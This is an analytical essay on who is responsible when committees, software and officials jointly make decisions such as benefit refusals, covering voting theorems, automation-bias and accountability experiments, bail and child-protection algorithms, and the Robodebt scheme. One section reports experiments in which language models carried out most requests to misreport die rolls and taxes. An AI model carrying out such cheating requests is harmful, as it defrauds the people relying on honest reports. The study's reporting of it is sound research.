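Suppose three reviewers look at an application from a woman who qualifies. Each can flag it as doubtful, and the office refuses her if at least two of them do. All three wrongly flag it. If any one of them had not, the other two flags would still have been enough to refuse her. Since no reviewer could have prevented the refusal alone, nobody is counterfactually responsible for it, and the refusal leaves a responsibility gap.

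If only two of the three reviewers had flagged the application, either could have prevented the refusal by voting differently. But under the definition, a reviewer is responsible only if they had an option that would have prevented the refusal whatever the others did. Reviewers who vote at the same time never have such an option, because the other two might both flag the application, so no reviewer is responsible for any wrongful refusal.

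The office could instead make them vote in turn, with each reviewer knowing the earlier votes. That helps in some cases:

| Ines | Omar | Ruth | Who could have guaranteed that the applicant was paid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags | Flags | Flags or doesn't | Nobody |
| Flags | Doesn't flag | Flags | Ruth |
| Doesn't flag | Flags | Flags | Omar and Ruth |

When Ines and Omar both flag the application, Omar could not have guaranteed payment, because Ruth might still have flagged it. Ruth could not have guaranteed it either, because the refusal is settled before her turn. When only Omar and Ruth flag it, both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility, and they worry that it lets each person blame the other.

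It seems wrong that three people can escape responsibility because they all made the same mistake. *Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) avoids this by defining a person as responsible if she can act on her own judgement, her action contributed to the outcome, and she had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to it.

An action contributes to an outcome if it belongs to a set of actions people actually took that was enough to produce the outcome, but would not have been enough without that action. Ines's and Omar's flags were together enough for a refusal, and neither was enough alone, so Ines's flag contributed even though Ruth flagged the application too. Suppose Ines thought that each colleague had an independent 10% chance of flagging it. The chance that neither would was 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, so by flagging it she ran a 19% risk of contributing to a refusal,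 which she could have avoided by not flagging it. She is therefore responsible, and so are Omar and Ruth if they had similar expectations.

A responsibility gap can still appear if each reviewer is justifiably certain that neither of the others will flag the application, because flagging it then seems to carry no risk. Braham and van Hees consider this unlikely in committees. Even a one-in-a-million risk would close the gap, since a reviewer who saw it would be responsible.

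### The discursive dilemma

Pettit's committee of three, which cut pay although every member opposed the cut, is a harder case. It is an example of the discursive dilemma, in which a group's majority answers to several questions lead to a conclusion that its members reject. Suppose the aid office may stop a recipient's payments only if she has savings, is fit for work and could find a job nearby. The reviewers vote on each condition:

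| | Has savings? | Fit for work? | Job nearby? | Stop payments? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ruth | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the office follows the three answers |

The recipient loses her payments although all three reviewers think she should keep them. The office could have the reviewers vote directly on whether to stop the payments, and she would keep them. But the office would then struggle to explain its decision, because for each condition for losing the payments, a majority of the reviewers believes she meets it.

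Pettit concludes that no individual is responsible for such a result. In a 2009 draft, *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, Braham and van Hees had already objected that such conclusions are drawn too quickly, because a member can vote strategically. Ines could have said that the recipient had no savings, and the payments would have continued. Braham and van Hees call this kind of gap a "normative void" because it exists only if morality forbids people to vote against their beliefs.

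This reply works better for a committee choosing between job candidates than for officials who have to report facts. If Ines believes the recipient has savings but records none, she is falsifying the file. If her job forbids that, Pettit is right about the three reviewers, though someone may still be responsible for choosing the voting rule.

### Why a procedure without gaps or fragments needs a dictator

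Braham and van Hees also study what they call fragmented responsibility, where people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. In their example, an economics department must choose between Ben, Alice and Charlie, and the chair breaks a tied vote in favour of Ben. Ben and Alice both work on social choice, the theory of group decisions, while Charlie is an econometrician. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the appointment of a social choice theorist but not for the appointment of a man. The reverse is true of the member who voted for Charlie, and only the chair is responsible for both features.

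They prove that if a procedure never leaves a gap and never fragments responsibility, it must have a dictator, meaning someone who can secure any outcome whatever the others do. The proof makes several assumptions:

- There are at least three possible outcomes.
- Any group of outcomes counts as a feature for which someone must be responsible, such as "Ben or Alice gets the job". The proof needs only some of these features.
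- Everyone has estimates of how likely the others are to act in various ways, and all of their own options are reasonable.
- The option that does most to bring about a feature also does most to avoid causing its opposite. Braham and van Hees admit that it may be hard to establish when this is true.

The proof supposes that there are no gaps or fragments and then shows that one person must hold all the power:

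1. Anyone responsible for one feature of an outcome must be responsible for all of them. Somebody is responsible for each feature, and responsibility is never fragmented.
2. A person who does everything she can to bring about outcome X is not responsible for the feature "not X". If everyone pushes for X, the result must therefore be X, because otherwise nobody would be responsible for "not X".
3. A longer argument of the same kind shows that if a group gets its way while everyone else pushes for something different, it can get its way whatever they do.
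4. Take the smallest group that can force X, and suppose it has at least two members. One member pushes for Y, the rest of the group for X, and everyone outside it for Z. A fourth outcome would leave a gap. Z can't win, because the outsiders could then force Z while the group could force X. X can't win either, because the group would then not need the member who pushed for Y. So Y wins, and she can force Y alone.
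5. Now she pushes for X and everyone else for Z. Z can't win, because the others could then force Z while she could force Y. So X wins, and she can force X alone. This contradicts the supposition that the smallest group had at least two members.

Some individual can therefore force X, and the same reasoning applies to every other outcome. It must be the same individual each time, because two people can't force different outcomes at once.

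The theorem doesn't cover a choice with only two outcomes, such as paying or refusing. For that choice, a majority vote by the three reviewers neither leaves a gap nor fragments responsibility under Braham and van Hees's definition, provided each reviewer thinks the others might vote either way. The theorem would apply if the office could also pay half the money. Even then, it shows only that some combination of votes causes one of these problems, and such combinations might be rare.

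Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than a dictator or a gap. A dictator decides without drawing on what other people know, and gaps can let culpable managers escape blame. Fragmentation makes it harder to compare people's shares of responsibility, but a refused applicant would probably prefer several partial answers to none.

### Deciding in turn

The stricter definition, which requires an option that works whatever the others do, leads to a similar result. In *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider procedures that end in yes or no and in which everyone knows what has happened so far. They prove that such a procedure has no gaps exactly when it is an "elected dictatorship", meaning that however events unfold, one person can at some point secure either answer.

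In one example, a dean can make a decision or pass it to a committee of three, which votes by secret ballot. No single committee member can guarantee a result, but the dean is responsible for whatever the committee decides, because she could have decided herself. By the same reasoning, a minister who could decide every application but leaves them to software is responsible for every refusal.

The theorem covers gaps for both answers, but a ministry may care more about one. If the aid office refused people only when all three reviewers flagged them, each reviewer could prevent a wrongful refusal by not flagging the application, so refusals would leave no gaps. Some undeserved payments would leave gaps, because a reviewer usually couldn't guarantee a refusal. A ministry that considers wrongful refusals much worse than undeserved payments might accept those gaps. The theorem does not hold if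 the procedure allows a third answer, such as "maybe".

Avoiding shared responsibility is about as difficult. In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that when people act in turn, a procedure that never makes two of them responsible must also be an elected dictatorship. With only two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. If an American president vetoes a bill and Congress fails to override the veto, for example, both are responsible for the bill's failure, since either could have prevented it.

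Jiang and Naumov show that whether anyone is responsible for an outcome can depend on the order in which people act. In their example, Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition as a team, and the team is disqualified unless a woman and a man from it wear the same colour. If all three choose their costumes independently, nobody can guarantee a match, so none of them is responsible if the team is disqualified. If Ann chooses last, she can always match one of the men, so she alone is responsible.

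In other cases no order helps. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board wrongly refuses, the governor can't overrule it, but the board couldn't have guaranteed clemency either, because the governor might have refused. On the strict definition, neither is responsible for the execution of an innocent prisoner. This is hard to believe of the board, which had the chance to support him and didn't.

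Checking a large procedure for gaps is also difficult. Thirty reviewers who can each flag an application or not can produce more than a billion combinations of votes. Jiang and Naumov prove that the general problem belongs to a class for which computer scientists don't expect to find an efficient method.

### Responsibility for the gap itself

*Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) calls anyone who could have prevented a responsibility gap second-order responsible. Under this definition, the clemency board is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the execution. If the board had supported the prisoner, the governor could have saved him, and would have been responsible if the execution still went ahead.

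In the aid office, the gap arises when Ines and Omar both flag the application. Either could have prevented the gap by not flagging the application, so both are second-order responsible. If nobody could have prevented a gap, there is a second-order gap, and we can ask who could have prevented that. Jiang and Naumov prove that if each of *n* people acts once, in a fixed order, and the bad outcome was avoidable, someone is responsible at order *n* or lower.

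This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because at higher orders a person may have been unable to protect the applicant and able only to make sure that somebody else would be responsible for failing her. It is still useful to demand this of whoever assigns work. In Jiang and Naumov's example, the chair of a conference is second-order responsible if a paper goes unreviewed because nobody was assigned to it. But an applicant who asks why she was refused would learn little from an official responsible only at the third order.

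Another approach is to hold a group responsible, since any two of the three reviewers could have saved the application by agreeing not to flag it. Jiang and Naumov object that this brings back the circle of blame, though in the aid office second-order responsibility also falls on two people.

### Moving power and adding duties

An organisation can also change who controls which decisions. If one reviewer had two of the three votes, she could prevent any wrongful refusal and would be responsible for every one that occurred, but her colleague's vote would no longer matter.

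Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, look for arrangements in which at least a chosen number of agents are responsible for every harm. In one example, six factories take turns, each dumping a load of waste into one of the two lakes within its reach, and the fish in a lake die if it receives four loads. If one AI agent directs the first three factories and another directs the last three, either can keep all the fish alive, so both are responsible if any die. Given a complete map of the possible sequences of decisions, their algorithm can efficiently find such an arrangement or show that none exists.

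Naumov and Tao treat shared responsibility as a defect, but Mohsen and Naumov treat it as a safeguard, because a second agent can prevent harm when the first makes a mistake. Sharing responsibility should therefore reduce harm, though it may make it harder to decide whom to blame when harm does occur.

A new duty can also close a gap without giving anyone more power. Suppose the reviewers vote at the same time, and a rule forbids Ines to flag an application without first checking the payslip, which always shows whether the applicant qualifies. If she skips the check and flags a qualified applicant who is then refused, she has broken the rule. If she obeys it, she won't flag that applicant, so either Omar or Ruth could prevent the refusal. Someone is responsible in both cases. *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems* (Shi and Naumov, 2025) studies rules of this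 kind, which leave people free to coordinate but ensure that, if harm occurs, someone has either broken the law or failed to use a power to prevent it. Finding the smallest set of such rules is computationally hard in general, although approximate methods exist.

### The Accountability Horizon

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, argue that no arrangement can work once AI agents become independent enough. Their theorem is about feedback loops between people and AI agents, such as software that advises an official and then adapts to her decisions. It uses four axioms about how to divide responsibility for an outcome:

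- Only those whose actions affect the outcome can have a share.
- Nobody's share can exceed the probability of the outcome, given her action and what she knows.
- At least one share must reach some minimum size.
- The shares must add up to 1.

One formal model defines an AI agent's autonomy as the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often the agent does things its supervisor would not have approved, and the second is how far its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let *a* be the lowest autonomy score of any AI agent in the loop.

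The proof considers an outcome that depends only on the members of the loop, so only they can have a share of the responsibility for it. None of them can predict the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*, so no share can be larger than that. In a loop with *n* members, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *a*), which is less than 1 whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*. In a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. At *a* = 0.7, each of the three members can have at most 30% of the responsibility, so at least 10% of it belongs to nobody.

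The arithmetic is correct, but the axioms already contain most of the conclusion. The staffed aid office, which has no software and no loop, sends 2,100 refusals a year, and 200 are wrong, so each refusal has roughly a 10% chance of being a mistake. If a single official there knows no more than that, the second axiom limits her share of responsibility for a mistake to about 10%, while the fourth requires someone to bear the other 90%. By the second axiom, a drunk driver with a 1% chance of hitting a cyclist could also bear only 1% of the responsibility for doing so. The axiom treats the probability of an outcome and a person's share of responsibility for it as comparable, but they are different quantities.

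Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that responsibility can always be divided properly below the threshold. To reach this conclusion, they assume that the probabilities that the members of the loop foresee add up to at least 1, which is false in the official's case. Their tests on 3,000 simulated systems can't show whether the claim is true because, as they acknowledge, the tests check only that the model is internally consistent.

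Their axioms also let software hold a share of the responsibility. In their hospital example, a loop contains one physician and two AI systems, and *a* is 0.175, far below the threshold. The physician's share can be at most 82.5%, so the AI systems must hold at least 17.5%. Anyone who thinks software can't be responsible would say there was already a gap. The proof also restricts responsibility to members of the loop, which excludes whoever built or installed the system. Philosophers who think someone is always responsible would trace responsibility to those people. The argument that such closed outcomes always exist seems to leave out people outside the loop who send information into it, although the model allows for them.

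Tibebu and Shemtaga accept that their theorem doesn't apply without a feedback loop, and that it no longer holds if accountability requires only that the group as a whole caused the outcome. The theorem is stronger evidence that feedback can make outcomes hard to predict than that it makes accountability impossible.

### Power without knowledge or duty

Jiang and Naumov show with an example how far counterfactual responsibility can be from blame. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry ran into the back of his car and broke his neck. The lorry was too heavy to stop in time, so its driver could not have prevented the crash. The uncle could have prevented it by driving on, so he is the one who is counterfactually responsible, although he was trying to obey the law. The model does not include a duty to keep a safe distance, which most people would consider first when assigning blame.

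Responsibility can also depend on what people know. Naumov and Tao discuss drawing straws, where one choice would certainly avoid the short straw but the person choosing doesn't know which. They therefore also study a definition that counts people as responsible only if they knew how to prevent the outcome. With incomplete information, an elected dictatorship no longer rules out responsibility gaps, because the person with the power to decide may not know how to use it to prevent the outcome.

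Power also comes in degrees. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives more responsibility to an agent with an 80% chance of stopping an outcome than to one with a 40% chance. But a junior reviewer may have the same vote as her manager and still be afraid to disagree with him. Braham and van Hees deliberately leave out such influence, along with people's formal roles and offices. The models also largely leave out who must put things right afterwards. Collins (2018), in *Collective Responsibility Gaps*, treats this as a kind of responsibility separate from causal and moral responsibility.

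So a ministry could formally close every responsibility gap by letting one official overturn any refusal. She would then be counterfactually responsible for all 200 wrongful refusals, because she could have prevented them by approving everyone. But if she had only a minute for each file, she could not have told which refusals were wrongful.

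## Whether a responsible human makes decisions better

If the official who can overturn any refusal had 20 minutes for each file instead of one, she might catch many of the mistakes by noticing things the software had missed. She might also read more carefully if she knew she would have to justify her decisions. The first benefit comes from involving a person, and the second from making her accountable. A ministry could have either benefit without the other, and few experiments measure both.

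### When having to justify a decision helps

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed psychological research on when accountability makes people less biased, when it makes them more biased and when it makes no difference. In a 2017 interview with Government Executive, Tetlock said that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps, he said, only when people expect, before they decide, to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and when they feel no pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

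These conditions make sense if people mainly want approval. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of an earlier paper by Tetlock, lists among his assumptions that people generally want to keep the respect of those they answer to. People who know what their audience thinks can agree with it, and people who have already committed themselves can look for excuses. Thinking harder is the best way to win approval only when neither is possible.

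Many officials answer for their decisions under worse conditions. If a minister has promised to cut aid spending, her officials know which decisions will please her. When a parliamentary committee questions them after a scandal, they must defend decisions they have already made.

### Trusting a machine that is usually right

An official who works with software can also make mistakes that she wouldn't make alone. *Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew a simulated aircraft. Over eight trials they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of the students had an automated aid that told them when to respond. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events and wrong instructions for six others. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

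Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't mention, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Psychologists call this tendency automation bias. The students underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%.

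Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for students without it. Someone who cared only about results would keep the aid, but the students were there partly to catch its mistakes, and they became much worse at noticing what it missed.

Accountability can reduce this bias. In 2000, Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that students showed less of it when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated battle, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared among those who were accountable.

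It is less clear that accountability helps professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits fly simulated flights, and found that making them accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more, but they may just have been more conscientious. Professional pilots may also feel so responsible already that an experimenter can't make them feel much more so.

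In another experiment published in 2000, Skitka's group found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Training people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong instructions, but not how often they missed events.

### Telling doctors who is responsible

The newest experiment tests responsibility more directly. For *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, published in July 2026, Liu and Wu asked 96 Chinese physicians to diagnose ten cases adapted from a medical licensing exam. After each diagnosis, the physicians saw the answer and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, and could change their own diagnosis if it differed from the model's. Liu and Wu randomly divided the physicians into four groups of 24 and told each group something different about responsibility.

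| What the physicians were told | Correct final diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% |
| The physician and the AI's developers are equally responsible | 49.6% |
| Responsibility depends on the case, with a reminder when the diagnoses differ | 71.7% |

Full responsibility made almost no difference. Equal responsibility may have done harm, but with so few physicians the drop of nearly ten points could be due to chance. Physicians in that group were also worse at judging how likely they were to be right. Only the reminders clearly improved accuracy.

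The groups' initial diagnoses were about equally accurate, so the difference arose after the physicians saw the AI's answer. But a reminder that didn't mention responsibility, such as "check the test results again", might have worked just as well, and Liu and Wu didn't test one. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence for interrupting people at the right moment than for making them responsible.

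Surveys of drivers also suggest that accepting responsibility isn't enough. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* describes research in which drivers generally accepted responsibility for a self-driving vehicle, but their sense of agency had no significant influence on whether they intended to take back control if something went wrong. Drivers who trusted the system more were less likely to stay aware of what was happening around them. *Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* (2026) is a registered experiment on both trust and accountability in how people use an AI forecasting tool, but it is due to run until December 2027.

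### Help that makes people worse at checking

Some kinds of software make automation bias worse. In *The efficiency-accountability tradeoff in AI integration* (2024), Spatola compared three kinds of chatbot help: instructions, answers, or both. In a later essay, *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (2026), he reports that people who received direct answers came to rely on the system more over time and were less able to spot even obvious errors when it later gave them wrong guidance. The essay gives no figures for the size of this effect.

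Spatola thinks the workplace matters as much as the software. In an office with strict targets, an official who questions the system loses time and may annoy her manager, but she loses nothing by accepting its answer. An aid office that measured its officials by how many files they closed would give them a reason not to check.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by AI errors. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a study of radiologists looking for cancer. When the AI was wrong, the accuracy of inexperienced and moderately experienced radiologists fell from around 80% to about 22%, while that of very experienced radiologists fell to 45%.

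Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* argues that keeping people vigilant costs more as errors become rarer. Someone reviewing the aid officials' refusals would find a mistake in roughly one letter in ten. If the software makes only 20 wrongful refusals among 1,920, she would have to read about 96 letters to find one, and she might well stop looking.

Reviewers may also be worst at correcting the errors that hurt applicants most. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they said came from either a person or an AI. When the score was too harsh, the experts' corrected marks were 22% further from the right mark if they thought the score came from an AI. When the score was too lenient, its stated source made no clear difference.

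More than half of the effect came from the experts' belief that the AI was more capable and more responsible for the score. That is a bad sign for the aid office, where a wrongful refusal is a harsh error. An official who half-believes that the software is responsible may let such a refusal stand, though marking schoolwork is different from deciding who gets help with the rent.

### Judges who overrule a score

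American bail decisions give researchers an unusually good chance to compare people with software, because many judges see a computed estimate of the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a crime before trial, but can ignore it. One serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, studies bail decisions in one American city. Judges there detained 12% of the low-risk defendants whom an algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of the high-risk defendants whom it recommended detaining, according to NBER's 2024 summary of the research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. The researchers estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge but had chosen which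 ones to release.

On average, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher when the judges chose. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and most made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

The two groups of judges had similar political views and years of experience, though the weaker ones were more likely to have worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges were also more easily swayed by irrelevant events. After dealing with someone arrested for a violent felony while on release, they released fewer of the unrelated defendants who came before them next. The better judges didn't do this, and in a survey they said they paid more attention to facts the algorithm didn't use, such as drug problems and whether the defendant could afford bail.

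All of these judges were responsible for their decisions, so responsibility alone can't explain why some improved on the algorithm and most did not. The difference seems to come from what they knew and how they used it.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which software recommendations did not significantly improve a judge's decisions. The judge saw a risk score and a recommendation in about half of the 1,891 cases, chosen at random. Following the recommendations automatically would generally have been worse than leaving decisions to the judge, and so would letting a large language model decide.

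The two results conflict less than they seem. Without seeing the software's recommendations, the Dane County judge demanded cash bail in about 25% of cases, while the software recommended it in about 37%. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted it as an error to demand bail from someone who would have behaved well anyway, so the software's severity counted against it. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removed differences in severity. An algorithm can rank defendants well by risk even if its threshold for recommending bail is too strict, and people can change that threshold.

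Software may also change a judge's decisions by letting her shift the blame for mistakes. Albright studied a period when bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright thinks the recommendations may have reduced the judges' liability for mistakes.

If that is right, accountability had been making the judges harsher. If a judge releases a man and he then commits a crime, her name may appear in the newspaper, but few people will ever hear about a harmless man she detained. Reducing her liability improves her decisions if fear made her detain too many people, and makes them worse if that fear kept dangerous people in jail.

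*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, concludes that these aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions in American courts.

### Social workers with a second source of information

Child protection offers the best evidence that people and software can do better together. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a trial in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They usually have only minutes for each report. For randomly selected children among the 4,681 in the trial, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years.

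Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could see the score. A combined measure of harm also improved, but only slightly. The teams did not investigate more families overall, nor were they more likely to investigate children with high scores.

This seems to be because the software and the social workers had different information. The score relied mainly on a family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. The teams could already look up nearly all of this history, but the score summarised it. Their notes suggest that, with the score, they paid more attention to what had changed in the family. Almost all the benefit was in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

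Grimon and Mills estimate that teams with the score did better than the software would have done alone. This part of the evidence is weaker because the law did not allow them to test it by letting the software decide for some of the children. The trial also did not measure the value of accountability, since the same social workers handled both groups of children and faced no professional consequences for ignoring the score.

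In a similar trial, reported in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo gave supervisors in Northampton County risk scores for some of 4,752 referrals, chosen at random. This time, the supervisors responded by arranging more services and foster care for the children at highest predicted risk, and there were fewer later reports of maltreatment.

People can also catch the software's mistakes. Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova studied a child-abuse hotline where a technical glitch made some risk scores wrong. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. Unlike the students in the flight simulator, they apparently used other information they had.

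A person who knows the work may be worth keeping even for routine administration. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran an experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency in which either managers or an algorithm chose analysts' cases. The share of cases finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm chose. Giving a case a suggested completion date raised timely completion by about 4 percentage points, which is nearly as large an effect as having a manager choose the cases, and setting a date takes much less work.

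These studies suggest that overriding software helps when people have relevant information that the software lacks, and the time to use it. It does harm when they react to something irrelevant, as the weaker judges did. An official in the aid office might usefully overrule the software because she has seen a payslip that it couldn't read, but probably not because the applicant seemed dishonest.

### Asking a machine to cheat

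The people discussed so far were trying to make good decisions. A minister may instead want her officials to refuse people who qualify. She would need to ask the officials to do this, and some might say no.

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on this kind of request. In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Some reported the numbers themselves, and the others had a machine report for them. How they instructed the machine greatly affected how honest the reports were.

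| How people reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule saying what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment with 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results. A person who cheats by writing rules has to write something like "if the die shows one, report six", whereas with the dial she can ask for profit without specifying any false reports. Köbis and colleagues think this lets people cheat without having to see themselves as dishonest.

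The minister could do the same. She might be ashamed to write "refuse 100 people who qualify", but more comfortable asking a supplier to make the software put more weight on savings.

In another experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and people did not clearly ask machines for more of it than they asked humans. But across this experiment and a similar one about tax evasion, human agents carried out only about 25–40% of requests to cheat fully, even though they lost money by refusing, while language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the dice game and 60% in the tax game.

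All four models were released before 2025, and newer ones may refuse more often. Explicit prohibitions also helped, especially a message attached to the user's instructions that banned misreporting the die rolls under any circumstances. General reminders about honesty worked less well, so an organisation would have to anticipate each kind of cheating.

The human agents' refusals are strong evidence for keeping people involved, but not for holding them accountable. The agents had a financial reason to obey and apparently nothing to fear if they did. They refused because they didn't want to cheat. An official who feared her minister might be more obedient.

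### Mistakes that nobody reports

Blame can also prevent an organisation from learning about mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport and had descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew never heard about it.

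The US aviation regulator responded by encouraging pilots to report their mistakes, but many didn't want to confess to the organisation that could suspend their licences. Since 1976 NASA, which can't punish them, has collected the reports instead. It removes identifying details before sharing what it learns. The regulator also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the pilot reports them within ten days, but not for crimes or accidents.

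Denmark offers a clearer comparison of reporting before and after such protection. In 2001 it passed a law that gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and protection from punishment for most mistakes they reported. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law also made it an offence not to report, so we can't attribute the whole increase to the protection. Regulators need to know about problems to fix them, but more reports don't prove that flying became safer.

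The aid office has the same problem. Suppose a clerk realises that he refused a woman who qualified. If he expects to lose his job for it, he has a good reason to leave her file closed. The threat of blame may have made him more careful when he decided, but now it discourages him from correcting the mistake. Replacing him with software removes his reason to hide it, but the software's supplier and the minister who bought it may be just as reluctant to admit a mistake.

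Confidential reporting leaves some responsibility in place. A Danish air traffic controller still has to answer for a mistake by explaining what happened, and can be punished for hiding it, but he isn't blamed for the mistake itself. This works less well for victims. Although other pilots can learn of a danger from a report without names, an applicant can't use one to find out who refused her.

### What accountability adds to a person

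Most of the largest benefits in these studies came from having a person with useful knowledge or a conscience. The Colorado social workers understood the new allegations, the best bail judges noticed facts that the algorithm didn't use, and many human agents refused to cheat. None of those studies compared accountable people with unaccountable ones. Having a person present helped little when she had nothing to add, as with the second crew member in the flight simulator.

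The effects that do seem to come from accountability are smaller and less reliable. Students who had to answer for their accuracy relied less blindly on automation, but pilots didn't improve significantly, and physicians with full responsibility did no better than those who had been told nothing. Accountability can also change people's decisions without making them more accurate, as it may have done with the bail judges, and it can make people hide their mistakes.

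To separate the two effects, a ministry would need to divide similar applications at random into at least three groups. Software alone would decide one group, officials who would never have to explain their decisions would review another, and officials who knew they would have to explain them would review the third. No study described here did this with real decisions. Until one does, a ministry has good reason to expect fewer wrongful refusals when a reviewer can see payslips and has 20 minutes for each file, but much less reason to expect fewer just because her name is on the letter.

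## Public and insurance systems in which no one answered

Before 2015, when Australian officials suspected that someone had been overpaid benefits, they checked her file, contacted her and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked her employer for details of her pay. They reviewed about 20,000 cases a year this way. The government then automated most of this work in a scheme that became known as Robodebt, and by late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week, many of them to people who owed nothing.

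People chose the rules and targets that did the damage in Robodebt and in similar failures in Michigan, the Netherlands and American health insurance. These cases are obvious examples for anyone who thinks a decision needs a responsible person behind it, but it is not clear that the failures happened because no one was responsible.

### Robodebt's averages

Australian law based a person's benefit on what she earned each fortnight, but the tax office knew only what her employer had paid her over a longer period, often a whole year. An overview by the royal commission that later investigated the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the software dealt with this. If the employer's figure didn't match what the person had declared, she was sent a letter instructing her to go online and explain. If she didn't reply, couldn't explain the difference or agreed with the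 employer's figure, the software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. She correctly declares no income while on benefits. Her employer reports A$13,000, which the software spreads over 26 fortnights, so she appears to have earned A$500 in each and hidden it while claiming. Suppose also that the rules let her earn A$150 a fortnight before she loses 50 cents of benefit for each further dollar. The software calculates that she was overpaid A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 in all, and adds a 10% penalty of A$227.50, although she owes nothing.

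Averaging income is accurate only for people whose pay is steady. Peter Whiteford, who analysed the scheme for the commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that steady pay is unlikely for people without standard full-time hours, and especially for students, because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. He warned about the problem in 2017. According to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*, he thought at the time that officials "can't possibly have done that".

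The department could have expected many people not to answer, since only about 40% got in touch during trials in 2015. Letters went to old addresses, and officials left out the compliance division's telephone number so that people would have to respond online. Some people who logged on confirmed the annual total, which was correct, without knowing that the software would average it. By late January 2017, the department had raised debts calculated by averaging against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. To dispute a debt, a person might need payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for six months.

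### Who could have stopped it

Two departments were involved: Human Services ran the scheme, and Social Services was responsible for the policy. Both had repeated warnings.

| When | Warning | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' own lawyers say averaging may not be consistent with the law | The proposal that goes to cabinet doesn't mention averaging and says no new law is needed |
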